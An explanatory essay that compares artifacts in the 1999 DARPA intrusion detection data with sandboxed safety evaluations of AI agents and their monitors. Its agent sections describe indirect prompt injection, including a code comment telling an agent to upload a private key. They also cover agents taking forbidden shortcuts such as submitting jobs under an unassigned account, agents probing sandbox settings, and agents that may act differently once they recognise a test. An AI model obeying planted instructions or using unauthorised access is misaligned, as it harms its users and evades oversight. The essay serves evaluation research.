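# What flawed intrusion detection benchmarks predict about sandboxed safety evaluations of AI agents

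## How intrusion detectors and AI agents are tested

An intrusion detection system, or detector, is software that reads network traffic or a computer's own activity records and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Organisations run detectors because firewalls and security policies do not stop every break-in. In 1998 and 1999, Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), ran the most comprehensive tests of detectors to date. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, sponsored them. The laboratory simulated an air force base, filled its network with synthetic traffic and launched scripted attacks. Other researchers kept using the recorded data for years, and some found that part of the detectors' measured performance came from how the laboratory had made the data.

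Safety researchers now test AI agents in a similar way. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a system that adds planning, memory and tool use to a large language model, so that it can act as well as answer. In a sandboxed agentic safety evaluation, the agent works in a contained or simulated environment while researchers count its harmful or unauthorised actions. The researchers build the environment, write the attacks and decide in advance what counts as a failure, much as Lincoln Laboratory did. It is therefore reasonable to predict that the newer tests will have the faults found in the older ones.

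### Detectors and their errors

Network-based detectors read packets that a program called a sniffer copies from the network. Host-based detectors read the logs that a machine keeps of its own processes and files. The choice of data limits which attacks a detector can catch. For example, an attack typed at the victim's own keyboard may send no packets for a network-based detector to read.

Detectors also differ in what they look for. Signature detection compares the records with patterns from known attacks. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, point out that this leaves defenders behind attackers, since someone has to know an attack before writing its signature. Anomaly detection builds a model of normal activity from training data and flags departures from it, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks.

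A toy case from Mahoney and Chan shows how anomaly detectors score a new value. Suppose a traffic field takes the values A, A, B, B, B during training, and then C arrives. Their own detectors give a new value the score *tn/r*, where *t* is the time since the last new value, *n* is the number of training observations and *r* is the number of different values among them. C therefore scores 3 × 5 / 2, or 7.5. A frequency-based detector instead uses the inverse of the estimated probability, which is one in six for C, giving a score of 6. Both scores are high because C is new. An anomaly detector can thus catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but its baseline for "normal" comes entirely from the training traffic. If later traffic is unlike the training traffic, the scores mean little.

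A detector can err by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm over something harmless. Suppose a network carries 10,000 sessions in a day, 20 of them attacks.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 50 | 9,930 | 9,980 |
| Total | 65 | 9,935 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector monitors 10,000 sessions, 20 of which are attacks, and it raises an alarm on 15 of the attacks and 50 of the harmless sessions. Its detection rate, the share of attacks that set off an alarm, is 75%, and its miss rate is the remaining 25%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless sessions that set off an alarm, is about 0.5% (50 of 9,980). Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 23% (15 of 65). So about three in four alarms are false despite the low false-alarm rate. That proportion depends on the attack rate, the share of all sessions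 that are attacks.

Many detectors attach a score to each alarm, and the operator chooses a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against false alarms at every threshold. When both axes are rates, the area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless case. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

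### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

According to *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, the laboratory wanted the 1998 evaluation to focus research on core technical problems, give an unbiased measure of current performance and drive improvement by exposing weaknesses. The evaluation followed the model of DARPA's yearly speech recognition contests, where shared data had let many groups compare methods and had made it easier for newcomers to enter the field. As far as the team knew, nobody had yet used shareable data to test many detectors against many attacks while also measuring false alarms on realistic traffic.

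Getting such data was the hard part. The laboratory considered three plans:

- Record real traffic on a working network and attack that network. This would have exposed private information and could have damaged the systems.
- Clean real traffic of everything private and insert attacks into the result. Somebody would have had to check every e-mail, file transfer and web session, and the team also saw how difficult it would be to insert attacks without leaving artifacts.
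- Recreate both the ordinary traffic and the attacks on a private network. The laboratory chose this one. It could share the result freely, and because it launched every attack itself, it knew the correct answers.

The private network simulated a small air force base, later named Eyrie, and its connection to the internet. A few real machines appeared as thousands. Programs simulated secretaries, programmers and managers who sent mail, browsed the web and logged in to remote computers. The laboratory generated some of the e-mails from word-pair frequencies in about 10,000 real messages and took others from public mailing lists. Human actors performed tasks that were too complex to script.

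*Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation* (Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, 2000) lists ten features of the test traffic that the team matched to measurements from one real base in early 1998, including the number of connections per day, the rise and fall of traffic over the day, and how often users mistyped their passwords. The team also adjusted the wording of mails and sessions so that the Air Force's own detector would raise about as many false alarms as it did in service. That detector looked for suspicious keywords. An anomaly detector may react to quite different features, so this calibration doesn't show how one would perform on a real network.

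Each attack took a week to a month to develop. Some were probes, which scan a network for weak points, and some were denial-of-service attacks, which disrupt a machine or a service. In others, an outsider gained access to a machine or an ordinary user gained administrator rights. In 1998 six research groups received seven weeks of training data with labelled attacks, then two weeks of test data without labels. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems detected between 63% and 93% of the attack types included in the training data, depending on the category. The best systems missed roughly half of the new attacks in the two weakest categories, according to the 1998 report, but the laboratory's later summary gives a detection rate below 25% for those attacks.

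The 1999 evaluation therefore focused on new attacks. *The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports that eight groups took part with 18 systems. Two of the three weeks of training data contained no attacks, because people involved in the first round had asked for clean data to train anomaly detectors. The other training week contained 43 instances of 18 attack types, by Mahoney and Chan's count. The two test weeks contained 201 instances of 58 types, 40 of which had not appeared in training.

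Each group submitted a list of alerts, each with a date, a time, the victim's address and a score. An alert was a hit if it named the right victim and fell within the duration of an attack, with 60 seconds' leeway before and after. Other alerts were false alarms, except that the laboratory ignored those that fell during attacks outside a system's declared scope. The laboratory then lowered the score threshold and credited each system with its best detection rate at no more than ten false alarms a day, or 100 over the ten test days. This limit was strict relative to the traffic, since the 1998 test data had contained about 66,000 normal sessions a day, and ten false alarms came to 0.015% of them. It was strict because, in the view of Lippmann and colleagues, a detector that raises hundreds of false alarms a day costs too much to run, and analysts stop trusting it.

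On these terms, the top four systems detected between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. Each group declared beforehand what its system covered, and the laboratory scored the system on those attacks alone. Coverage varied widely. In the laboratory's own tally for four strong systems, which sets no limit on false alarms, the systems detected 85 of 169 attacks, 81 of 173, 41 of 102, and 15 of 27. The last of these has the highest percentage, but it examined only the files of one type of machine and caught about 7% of all 201 attacks.

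On average, the best system in each category still detected only 19% of new attacks, compared with 72% of old attacks in their plain form. All the systems completely missed the same ten of the 58 attack types.

Lippmann and colleagues wrote that the laboratory's false-alarm figures could serve to compare detectors on common data but might not represent false alarms at any working site. Traffic on the test network was light, its mix of services hardly changed, and participants had weeks of it on which to tune their systems. The team planned to check the false-alarm rates on live traffic. By the time of the second report, more than 90 sites had downloaded all or part of the 1998 data, and developers used it to build new detectors as well as to compare existing ones.

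### Three kinds of agent test

Security engineers have long used "sandbox" to mean an enclosure that limits what an untrusted program can reach. In *AI Sandboxes*, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) extend the term to a bounded, instrumented experiment with a system under test, an environment, a boundary, and the means to record and intervene. They warn against treating evidence from such an experiment as a guarantee about deployment, a caution similar to the one Lincoln Laboratory gave about its false alarms.

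Most safety tests of AI agents now run in sandboxes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and classes 34 as sandboxed, four as running real tools in containers, and only one as live. The three types of test that matter for a comparison with intrusion detection are misbehaviour tests, injection tests and monitor tests.

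A misbehaviour test checks whether an agent does something wrong when it gets the chance. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested agents on seven office-like tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut that the rules forbid in most versions. In one task, the agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline. It can request priority under its assigned account, or submit the job under a more powerful account it was not assigned. Ten models each attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions. A program then inspected the final state of the sandbox to determine which route the agent took. After two manual corrections, the agents had taken the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%).

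Two models account for about two thirds of the cases behind the 5.1% average. Blocking the official route, so that only the shortcut would finish the job, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline. The average therefore depends on the chosen mix of tasks and conditions as much as on the models. The test is meant to measure propensity (what a model tends to choose) rather than capability (what it is able to do), so an agent that could take the shortcut but declines counts as safe, whatever its reason.

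An injection test checks whether an agent resists instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, document or file that the agent reads while working for an honest user. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, as Chhabra and colleagues explain, the user is the attacker and types the malicious instruction. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) built 40 tasks and 56 attack scenarios to test indirect injection. A comment in a program file might contain an instruction to upload a private security key. Each run takes place in its own isolated container, and the team ran the tasks with and without planted instructions to compare the results.

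Nguyen and colleagues scored the runs in two ways. Programs checked the container for traces of a successful attack, such as a request to an address the attacker controlled. A language model also read the record of each run and judged whether the planted text had influenced the agent's actions; noticing or quoting the text did not count. Across the 19 models tested, the average attack success rate was 19.6% according to the language model and 15.4% according to the programs. The language model's judgments put the rates for individual models between 3.2% and 41.9%. The team also recorded whether the agent finished its proper task, but Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 benchmarks they studied measure only safety, and such a test cannot distinguish a safe agent from one that refuses everything.

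A monitor test evaluates the program or model that watches an agent, rather than the agent itself. The monitor in *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, sends each message and tool call separately to a small language model, which returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. By default, the monitor blocks any action that scores 0.5 or more. Participants in the 1999 evaluation also returned scores between 0 and 1, and tuning a network detector likewise involves choosing a threshold.

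AI monitors are also scored on the same errors as intrusion detectors. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines a miss rate, the share of bad cases that the monitor passes, and a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. It pairs each of 1,505 examples of bad behaviour in answers, code and reasoning with a harmless response. Among 22 models tested as monitors, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with fewer misses tended to raise more false alarms, though the correlation was moderate (−0.54). Most of the samples are single responses, not long sandbox runs, so the results are better evidence of how monitors trade one error for the other than of how they would perform over such runs.

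Control evaluations test a monitor, often together with other safeguards, under harder conditions. Evaluators assume that the agent itself is trying to cause harm and check whether the safeguards would limit the damage. The result describes the safeguards and does not depend on whether the agent actually intends harm.

### How the two fields correspond

| Intrusion detection | Agent safety testing |
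| --- | --- |
| Detector | Monitor |
| Network traffic and host logs | Trace: the recorded sequence of tool calls and replies |
| Attack script | Scenario: a planted instruction, a tempting shortcut or a scripted bad action |
| Background activity of simulated users | Ordinary agent work on harmless tasks |
| Simulated air force base | Sandbox |
| The laboratory's list of attack times and victims | Programmed checks, or the verdict of a judge model |

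Monitor tests most closely resemble tests of intrusion detectors, because a monitor checks a trace as a detector checks traffic. In an injection test, the agent is in the position of the victim machine, but it also has to do part of the detector's job, since there may be no other defence between it and the planted text. In a misbehaviour test, the agent is the possible attacker, and the researchers count attacks instead of detections. Lessons about background activity and false alarms therefore apply to monitors almost unchanged, but each lesson needs its own argument before it can be applied to the other two types of test.

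Lincoln Laboratory could replay the same recorded network traffic to 18 detectors without its contents changing. The main difference with an agent is that it reads its surroundings, may conclude that they are artificial, and may then behave differently. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite earlier findings of both effects, and they kept their tasks low-key and realistic partly for that reason. In the simulated workplaces of *ClawsBench* (2026), agents listed system settings, tried to open databases and called services on the local machine. This does not show that they recognised a test, since an agent looking for a way to finish its task might do the same. Tests of monitors have the same problem when their traces come from an agent that had noticed it was being tested.

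### What inflated safety means

A test inflates safety when it makes a system look safer than the system would be in real use. Tests can also err in the other direction, and Li and colleagues note that when a language model imitates the tools instead of running real ones, close to a third of reported failures are spurious. They also find that, for similar risks, measured rates of unsafe behaviour are higher in more realistic environments. This suggests that the less realistic tests inflate safety, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so the comparison indicates the direction of the error better than its size.

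A misbehaviour test inflates safety when the agent takes harmful or unauthorised actions less often in the sandbox than it would in similar work outside. Scoring can also inflate safety, even when the agent behaves naturally. *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on a real operating system, found that judging agents by their statements without checking their actions gives "systematically inflated safety estimates".

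This means that planted instructions in an injection test succeed less often than a real attacker's would. In *ClawsBench*, for example, only one agent in 7,224 runs explicitly identified a planted instruction as an attack. Other agents that were not compromised had failed to reach the text. The test would have scored them as safe, but their resistance would disappear once they became competent enough to open the right document.

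A monitor test overstates safety when its detection rate is higher, or its false-alarm rate lower, than the monitor would achieve in use. The false-alarm rate matters because operators who face too many false alarms raise the threshold or stop reading the alerts, and real attacks then get through. It is easy to overlook because a false alarm does no direct harm. In a control evaluation, the same two errors lead evaluators to underestimate the harm a hostile agent could do.

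## How simulated traffic gave the attacks away

Matthew Mahoney and Philip Chan, computer scientists at the Florida Institute of Technology, built several anomaly detectors in the early 2000s and tested them on Lincoln Laboratory's 1999 data. The detectors scored well, but they caught some attacks through features that shouldn't have revealed them. They flagged attacks on public web and mail servers because the attacker's address was new, although public servers regularly get connections from new addresses. They caught others through a counter in the packet header that was unrelated to the attacks.

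Mahoney and Chan suspected generator artifacts, which are patterns that come from how the laboratory produced the data rather than from the behaviour the data represent. John McHugh had already complained that nobody had validated the evaluation's background traffic against real traffic. Mahoney and Chan made that comparison in their 2003 study.

### A counter that was off by one

Each packet carries a counter called the time to live, or TTL. The sending computer's operating system sets it to a fixed starting value, commonly 64, 128 or 255, and each router along the way subtracts one. A router that reduces the TTL to zero discards the packet, so a misrouted packet can't circulate forever. The TTL on arrival roughly indicates what kind of system sent the packet and how many routers it crossed.

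In the simulation, hostile packets arrived with a TTL one lower than that of the background traffic. Mahoney and Chan traced this to the test network, where the laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when both used the same network address. Seven otherwise unrelated attacks had TTLs of 253 or 126, values that never occurred in the training traffic. An anomaly detector could flag all seven without any information about what the attacker was doing.

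Mahoney and Chan first noticed the problem while developing PHAD, a detector that learns the normal values of 33 packet header fields. Mahoney and Chan (2001) reported in *PHAD* that the detector caught 72 of the 201 attacks at ten false alarms a day. Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues (2018), in *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection*, attribute 33 of Mahoney and Chan's detections in the 1999 data to TTL values. By 2003 Mahoney and Chan had removed the TTL field from PHAD. But removing one known artifact doesn't show how many others there are, so they looked for a more general way to expose them.

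### A detector that "could not possibly work"

They wrote a deliberately naive program called SAD, for Simple Anomaly Detector. It reads only connection requests, the packets an outside computer sends to open a connection to a machine on the protected network. From each request it reads a single byte, at a position the user chooses in advance. During training, SAD records which of the byte's 256 possible values occur, but not how often. During testing, it raises an alarm when the byte has a value that did not occur in training, unless another such value appeared in the previous 60 seconds.

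Mahoney and Chan trained SAD on the attack-free first week and tested it on the labelled attacks in the second. They kept every choice of byte that caught at least one attack per ten false alarms. They then retrained SAD with each of these bytes on the third week and ran it on the two test weeks. The traffic they used from the test weeks contains evidence of 177 of the 201 attacks.

The best version read the third byte of the sender's address (the 1 in 192.168.1.20, for example). It caught 79 of the 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms, well under the limit of 100. That result would have placed SAD among the top four systems of 1999. Mahoney and Chan chose this version after seeing the test results, an advantage the original participants didn't have, but this hardly matters because the versions that read the other three bytes caught 64, 67 and 71 attacks.

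To estimate how SAD would do on a real network, they mixed the simulated traffic with an equal number of hours of traffic from a university server and repeated the test. Some of the results:

| Byte that SAD reads | Simulated traffic: attacks caught / false alarms | Mixed with real traffic: attacks caught / false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 / 41 | 4 / 0 |
| Sender's address, third byte | 79 / 43 | 0 / 0 |
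| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 / 16 | 0 / 0 |
| TTL | 24 / 4 | 5 / 43 |
| TCP window size, high byte | 15 / 2 | 7 / 112 |
| TCP options, fourth byte | 15 / 2 | 0 / 255 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 / 0 | 4 / 1,664 |

The version that had caught 79 attacks now caught none. It also raised no false alarms, which means every value of the third byte in the test traffic had already occurred in training. Other versions did raise false alarms. The one that read the fourth byte of the TCP options, a set of connection settings, lost all 15 of its detections and raised 255 false alarms.

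The few detections that survived make sense. The four attacks still caught through the first address byte were all instances of *neptune*, which floods a server with connection requests from forged addresses. Those addresses came from unassigned address space, so a real server would not normally receive traffic from them either. Most of the other surviving detections were of attacks that require the attacker to write arbitrary values into the header.

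### Counting distinct values

SAD did well on the simulation because the simulated traffic varied so little. Mahoney and Chan showed this by counting *r*, the number of different values a field takes in attack-free traffic. The real traffic came from their computer science department's main server. They recorded 50 samples of two million packets each on weekdays between September and December 2002.

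| Field | Different values, simulated | Different values, real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client addresses in connection requests | 29 | 24,924 |
| TTL | 9 | 177 |
| TCP window size | 7 | 523 |
| First four bytes of TCP options | 1 | 103 |
| Names of browsers and crawlers in web requests | 5 | 807 |
| Versions of secure-shell (SSH) client | 1 | 32 |

The training weeks contained only 29 client addresses, so at least 227 of the 256 possible values of any address byte had never occurred. An attack from almost any new address would therefore set off SAD. The real sample had more than 800 times as many addresses as the simulated one but only about four times as many connection requests, so its larger size is far from enough to explain the difference in addresses.

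New values also kept appearing in the real traffic, while the simulation soon stopped producing them. Half of the 29 simulated addresses appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic. Of the real addresses, 53% first appeared in the second half of the recording, and 45% appeared in only one connection. A longer training period would not have eliminated the false alarms on a real network, because new addresses would have kept appearing after it ended.

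Low variety in the simulated traffic inflates performance in two ways for a detector that reacts to new values. First, some attacks stand out only because the simulated background lacks a value that is common elsewhere, such as a TTL of 253 or 126. A detector trained on real traffic would probably have encountered these values in training and would miss the attacks. Second, some attacks would still look unusual in real traffic, but so would much harmless traffic. In the simulation, every mail connection opens with a standard greeting except those belonging to two attacks. On the real server, 3% of mail connections skipped the greeting, so a rule that flagged its absence would have raised so many false alarms that the attacks would have been hard to find. The attackers could also have added the greeting without affecting either attack.

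The real traffic also contained harmless faults that the simulation lacked, such as packets with wrong checksums, data in fields that should be empty, and misspelled web headers. Without these faults in the simulated background traffic, a detector could catch an attack because of a mistake in how it was simulated. For *Smurf*, a flooding attack, the laboratory wrote an imitation instead of running published attack code, and the imitation sent packets with bad checksums. The real attack bounces packets off uninvolved machines, which should produce correct checksums, and bad ones occur in normal traffic anyway.

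The comparison has weaknesses. The university recorded its traffic about three years after the laboratory made the simulation, and some of the added variety in web requests comes from a newer version of the protocol. The real traffic also came from a university server, while the simulation represented an air force base. The gap in addresses is widest for connection requests. Across all the packet types they kept for analysis, Mahoney and Chan counted 1,023 simulated sender addresses and 27,632 real ones, a ratio of 27 to 1. New destination ports appeared faster in the simulation than in the real traffic. Still, many network detectors examine connection requests, and the choice of server alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

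Mahoney and Chan (2003) also looked for the cause in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratories Evaluation Data*, an earlier version of the same report. To check whether the laboratory had simulated individual machines badly, they compared outgoing connection requests from one simulated and one real machine, both running the Solaris operating system. The requests were almost identical, and both machines always used a TTL of 255 and the same kind of TCP option. They also checked the timing, because real network traffic comes in bursts separated by long gaps. In most cases, the simulated traffic was about as bursty as the real traffic, or more so.

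They concluded that the laboratory had modelled each source well but had used too few sources. Its custom software made a handful of machines look like thousands, and it could add users and addresses without adding the many versions of operating systems, servers and client programs found on the internet. This explains how the team could match the traffic to a real base on ten measured features and still leave such large artifacts, since matching the daily number of connections, for example, does not vary the TTL.

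### Mixing in real traffic

Mahoney and Chan thought it impractical to simulate internet traffic accurately, but they believed the laboratory had simulated most of the attacks correctly. So they kept the labelled attacks and added real background traffic from the university, leaving the simulated background in place. They shifted the timestamps of the real traffic so that it seemed to arrive during the simulation, with one hour of real traffic for each hour of simulated traffic.

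A simple argument shows why they didn't need to remove it. Let *r*<sub>S</sub> be the number of different values that a field takes in the simulated traffic, *r*<sub>R</sub> the number in the real traffic and *r*<sub>M</sub> the number in the mixture. The mixture contains every value that occurs in either source, so

max(*r*<sub>S</sub>, *r*<sub>R</sub>) ≤ *r*<sub>M</sub> ≤ *r*<sub>S</sub> + *r*<sub>R</sub>.

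For client addresses, *r*<sub>M</sub> must lie between 24,924 and 24,953, so the mixture is practically as varied as the real traffic. The method fails for destination addresses. The real traffic all went to one server and the simulated traffic went to 16 destinations, so by the same formula the mixture has 16 or 17 destination addresses, and any artifact in that field survives. Mahoney and Chan also could not test the contents of telnet remote logins or file transfers, because the university server had no telnet traffic and very little file transfer.

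If a detector can tell real traffic from simulated traffic, it may learn a separate model of each and keep exploiting the artifacts in the simulated traffic. Mahoney and Chan therefore had to inspect each detector separately, and usually had to modify the program or the data. For SPADE, a detector written by another group, they replaced the real server's address with the address of one of the four simulated victims, chosen at random.

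They then had to decide which detections were legitimate, meaning that the detector had reacted to something the attack really involves. Their criteria, which they called "somewhat subjective", included the following:

- A new sender address counts if the attack forges its address or targets a service that requires a login. It does not count for an attack on a public service.
- An unusual destination port counts for scans of unused ports, and Mahoney and Chan also allowed it, with some doubt, for attacks on a single port.
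- Unusual content counts for attacks on servers.
- Other odd header values count if the attacker has to fill in those fields by hand.
- Nothing in network traffic counts as a legitimate sign that an existing user has gained administrator rights.

Their most detailed results are for LERAD, one of their own detectors. LERAD learns rules from training traffic, for example that a request to a certain port begins with one of a few words. When a connection breaks a rule, LERAD scores it with the *tn/r* formula described earlier. It also tests its rules on the last tenth of the training data and discards any that raise an alarm there.

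LERAD detected 87 attacks in the simulated traffic at 100 false alarms, and Mahoney and Chan judged 49 of those detections legitimate. In the mixed traffic it detected 30, of which 25 were legitimate. The sender's address was the main reason for 26 of the 87 detections but for none of the 30. The five illegitimate detections in the mixed traffic were all based on the destination address, which mixing could not fix.

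The share of legitimate detections rose from 56% to 83%, which suggests that mixing removed artifacts as intended. But LERAD also lost 24 legitimate detections, close to half of them. This is partly because its rule testing discarded about half of its rules on mixed data, compared with 10% to 20% on simulated data. Patterns that always held in the simulation had exceptions in real traffic, so an attack might well have broken a sensible rule that harmless connections also broke. The 30 legitimate detections on mixed data are therefore a better guide to how LERAD would perform in use than the 49 on simulated data.

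The other detectors lost detections as well:

| Detector | Simulated traffic: detections (legitimate) | Mixed traffic: detections (legitimate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPADE, using sender addresses | 6 (2) | 1 (1) |
| PHAD, without TTL | 51 (31) | 23 (19) |
| ALAD | 47 (16) | 12 (10) |
| LERAD | 87 (49) | 30 (25) |
| NETAD | 128 (61) | 41 (27) |

The four detectors that Mahoney and Chan had written lost between 55% and 74% of their detections. Some of this loss may come from the scoring. Mixing nearly doubled the number of connection requests, while the limit stayed at 100 false alarms, so each detector had to be more selective. SPADE, which had a limit of 200 false alarms, provides a partial check. In the mode that uses sender addresses, it fell from six detections to one or two, depending on which weeks of real traffic went into the mixture. In its default mode, which ignores sender addresses,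 it went from eight detections to between seven and nine. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the drop came mainly from the unrealistic sender addresses rather than the extra traffic.

The simulated data were not good enough for comparing systems, even though the order of the five detectors did not change. SAD's 79 detections on the same simulated traffic put it ahead of PHAD and ALAD, but the same version detected nothing on mixed traffic. The ranking held only among detectors that all had some real ability, and a developer can't assume that a new detector has any.

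These results concern anomaly detectors that monitor network traffic. Mahoney and Chan expected signature detectors to be less affected, since they don't model the background. They also exempted the host logs, which real operating systems had produced. Their mixed traffic was also flawed, because it came from one server and its supposedly harmless part contained at least 33 suspicious web requests, which could have hidden some of the simulated attacks. They couldn't release the real traffic for privacy reasons, so other researchers could repeat the method but not the exact test.

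Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues later used a different tool and easily found the lack of damaged packets and the uniform spread of hosts (*Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, 2009). They noted that the data was still widely used even though researchers knew about the artifacts.

### The same artifact in newer data

A mistake documented in 2003 recurred in CIC-IDS-2017, a popular dataset from 2017. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) examined published machine-learning models for network traffic, including nPrintML, which detected attacks in that dataset. nPrintML takes 4,480 individual bits of packet headers as input for each connection. Its F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate, was 0.999 out of a possible 1.

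Such a model is too complex to inspect directly. Jacobs and colleagues used their program Trustee to build a small decision tree that reproduces the model's classifications, and then read the tree. Its top branches tested bits of the TTL. In the dataset, the attacks came from machines outside the monitored network and the harmless traffic came from machines inside it. Most of the attacks came from a Linux machine with a starting TTL of 64, and the distributed flooding attacks from a Windows machine with a starting TTL of 128. The model could separate all the flooding attacks using only the second and third most significant bits of the TTL.

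Removing the TTL did not solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues deleted it and other prominent fields one after another, retraining the model each time. With only one field of TCP options left, the model still had an F1 of 0.990.

Jacobs and colleagues then ran the original model on traffic from a university campus, and its average F1 fell to 0.282. It identified none of the 1,344 denial-of-service connections and 14% of the port scans. The drop had several causes, since the campus differed from the dataset in its users, its attacks and its labels, which came from another detector's alerts. For the port scans, though, they found that the model had learned to look for the absence of a second packet, because most scans in its training data consisted of only one, while most of the campus scans had more.

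A cleaner experiment from the same paper changed only the attack. Heartbleed makes a web server leak the contents of its memory. In CIC-IDS-2017, the attacker's connections stayed open between messages, which made them unusually long. A classifier trained on the dataset identified Heartbleed with an F1 of 1, although the test portion contained as few as three examples. When Jacobs and colleagues produced 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same tool but closed each connection once the server had leaked its data, the classifier missed all of them.

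The researchers could only examine models whose code and data were public, and they caution that their handful of cases does not represent the whole literature. Other work has nevertheless found similar problems in several datasets:

- Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, found the TTL artifact in NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, where harmless and hostile traffic again came from different machines.
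- In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) studied a recent dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. In six of its seven attack categories, one machine had sent 99.5% of the attack traffic. The dataset's creators had also recorded each kind of attack in its own period, so the date alone says a good deal about the label.
- *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) describes recordings in which harmless and malicious packets carry different link-layer labels, so that a model could sort them without examining the traffic itself.

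Detectors don't always use the artifacts available to them. When Roy and Minu removed addresses and other machine identifiers, their main model's score barely changed (88.4% before, 88.1% after). But adding timestamps to measurements of traffic behaviour raised its score from 92.6% to 99.3%. The 92.6% score varied by about eight points between random splits of the data, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

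Atif and Ali show how hard it can be to remove artifacts one by one. They trained a detector on one dataset, then tested it on held-out data from the same source and on a dataset from another institution. Without the TTL fields, F1 was 0.997 on the held-out data and 0.05 on the other institution's dataset. When they also removed four packet-length fields, the second score fell to 0.03, and it rose to 0.81 only after they removed three more fields. The 0.81 is probably somewhat optimistic, because they used the score on the second dataset to decide which fields to remove. The score on held-out data from the same source, which is the usual test, stayed above 0.996 throughout and so did not reveal the problem.

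### Scoring a method that should fail

Testers can check any benchmark with a system that, like SAD, lacks the information needed for the task. They train and score it under the same rules as the serious entries. If it scores well, something in the data other than the intended behaviour separates attacks from harmless activity. The check needs no real traffic or list of suspected artifacts, and a program like SAD takes little effort to write, so anyone with the 1999 data could have run the check before publishing a result.

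Atif and Ali automated a version of this. They ran a one-question classifier on each field separately and flagged for investigation any field that reached an F1 above 0.90. They note that a high score doesn't prove the field is an artifact, since some attacks really are easy to recognise. Someone still has to explain why the method should fail and check what it caught. For example, SAD's detection of *neptune* was legitimate, even though SAD as a whole was absurd.

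A low SAD score is weaker evidence than a high one because SAD reads only one byte. It would miss an artifact that consists of a combination of fields, which a learned detector might find. Jacobs and colleagues found that a classifier for encrypted traffic relied on redundant clues. A decision tree that tested just three bytes reproduced all its verdicts, but overwriting those bytes left the classifier's F1 at 0.955 because other bytes revealed the same answer. F1 fell to 0.398, about the level of guessing, only when they altered the first 128 bytes.

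Subtracting the score of a naive detector such as SAD from a serious detector's score does not measure the serious detector's real ability. SAD caught 79 of 177 attacks and the best system of 1999 caught 85 of 169, but the 1999 system may have caught many of the same attacks by recognizing actual signs of an attack. SAD's result does show that a score of around 45% on this benchmark was no evidence of an ability to detect attacks. A test of AI monitors can include the same kind of control, such as a scorer that sees only the length of each trace.

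## Monitors that learn the benchmark instead of the attack

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (October 2026) ran a check of this kind in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They trained five detectors on one benchmark and tested them on another. The detectors' AUROC ranged from 0.83 to 0.999 on the benchmark they were trained on, but all five did no better than chance on the other.

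The agents had been exposed to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent reads. The attack can work because the language model receives the user's request and the tool's reply as text in the same context, so it may follow the planted instruction as if the user had given it. A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so its trace is a natural place to look for evidence. The detectors in the study score the trace after the session has ended, so they can identify a hijack but not prevent it.

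### Two benchmarks and six detectors

The training data came from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which used one language model to write 12,536 complete traces, including the agent's thoughts, its tool calls and the tools' replies, without ever running an agent. The traces cover e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work. In 5,536 of them the agent obeys a planted instruction, and in 1,500 it refuses one. Another 4,000 show ordinary work. The last 1,500 are "hard negatives", whose harmless content resembles an attack, often because it mentions a transfer and an audit address at the user's own company.

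AgentDojo, the other benchmark, consists of recorded runs in which five commercial models used simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tools. A program checked whether the attacker's goal had been reached. The main test used 2,294 compromised runs and 392 harmless ones. Abbasi and colleagues separately scored another 4,987 runs in which the attack had failed.

They compared these detectors:

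- The behaviour model is a logistic regression on ten features, such as the number of tool calls and the length of the tools' replies.
- The combined model adds a count of how often the agent called each tool.
- The sequence model is a small neural network that reads the names of the tools in order, along with the ten behaviour features.
- The step-embedding model turns the text of each step into a vector and passes the vectors to a small transformer.
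- The word-frequency model is a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the whole trace. It ignores the order of the steps.
- AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, is a prompt for a large language model. It shows the model what the user asked for and each action taken up to that point, and asks it to judge whether the newest action serves some purpose other than the user's. It leaves out the tools' replies, so the model never reads the planted text.

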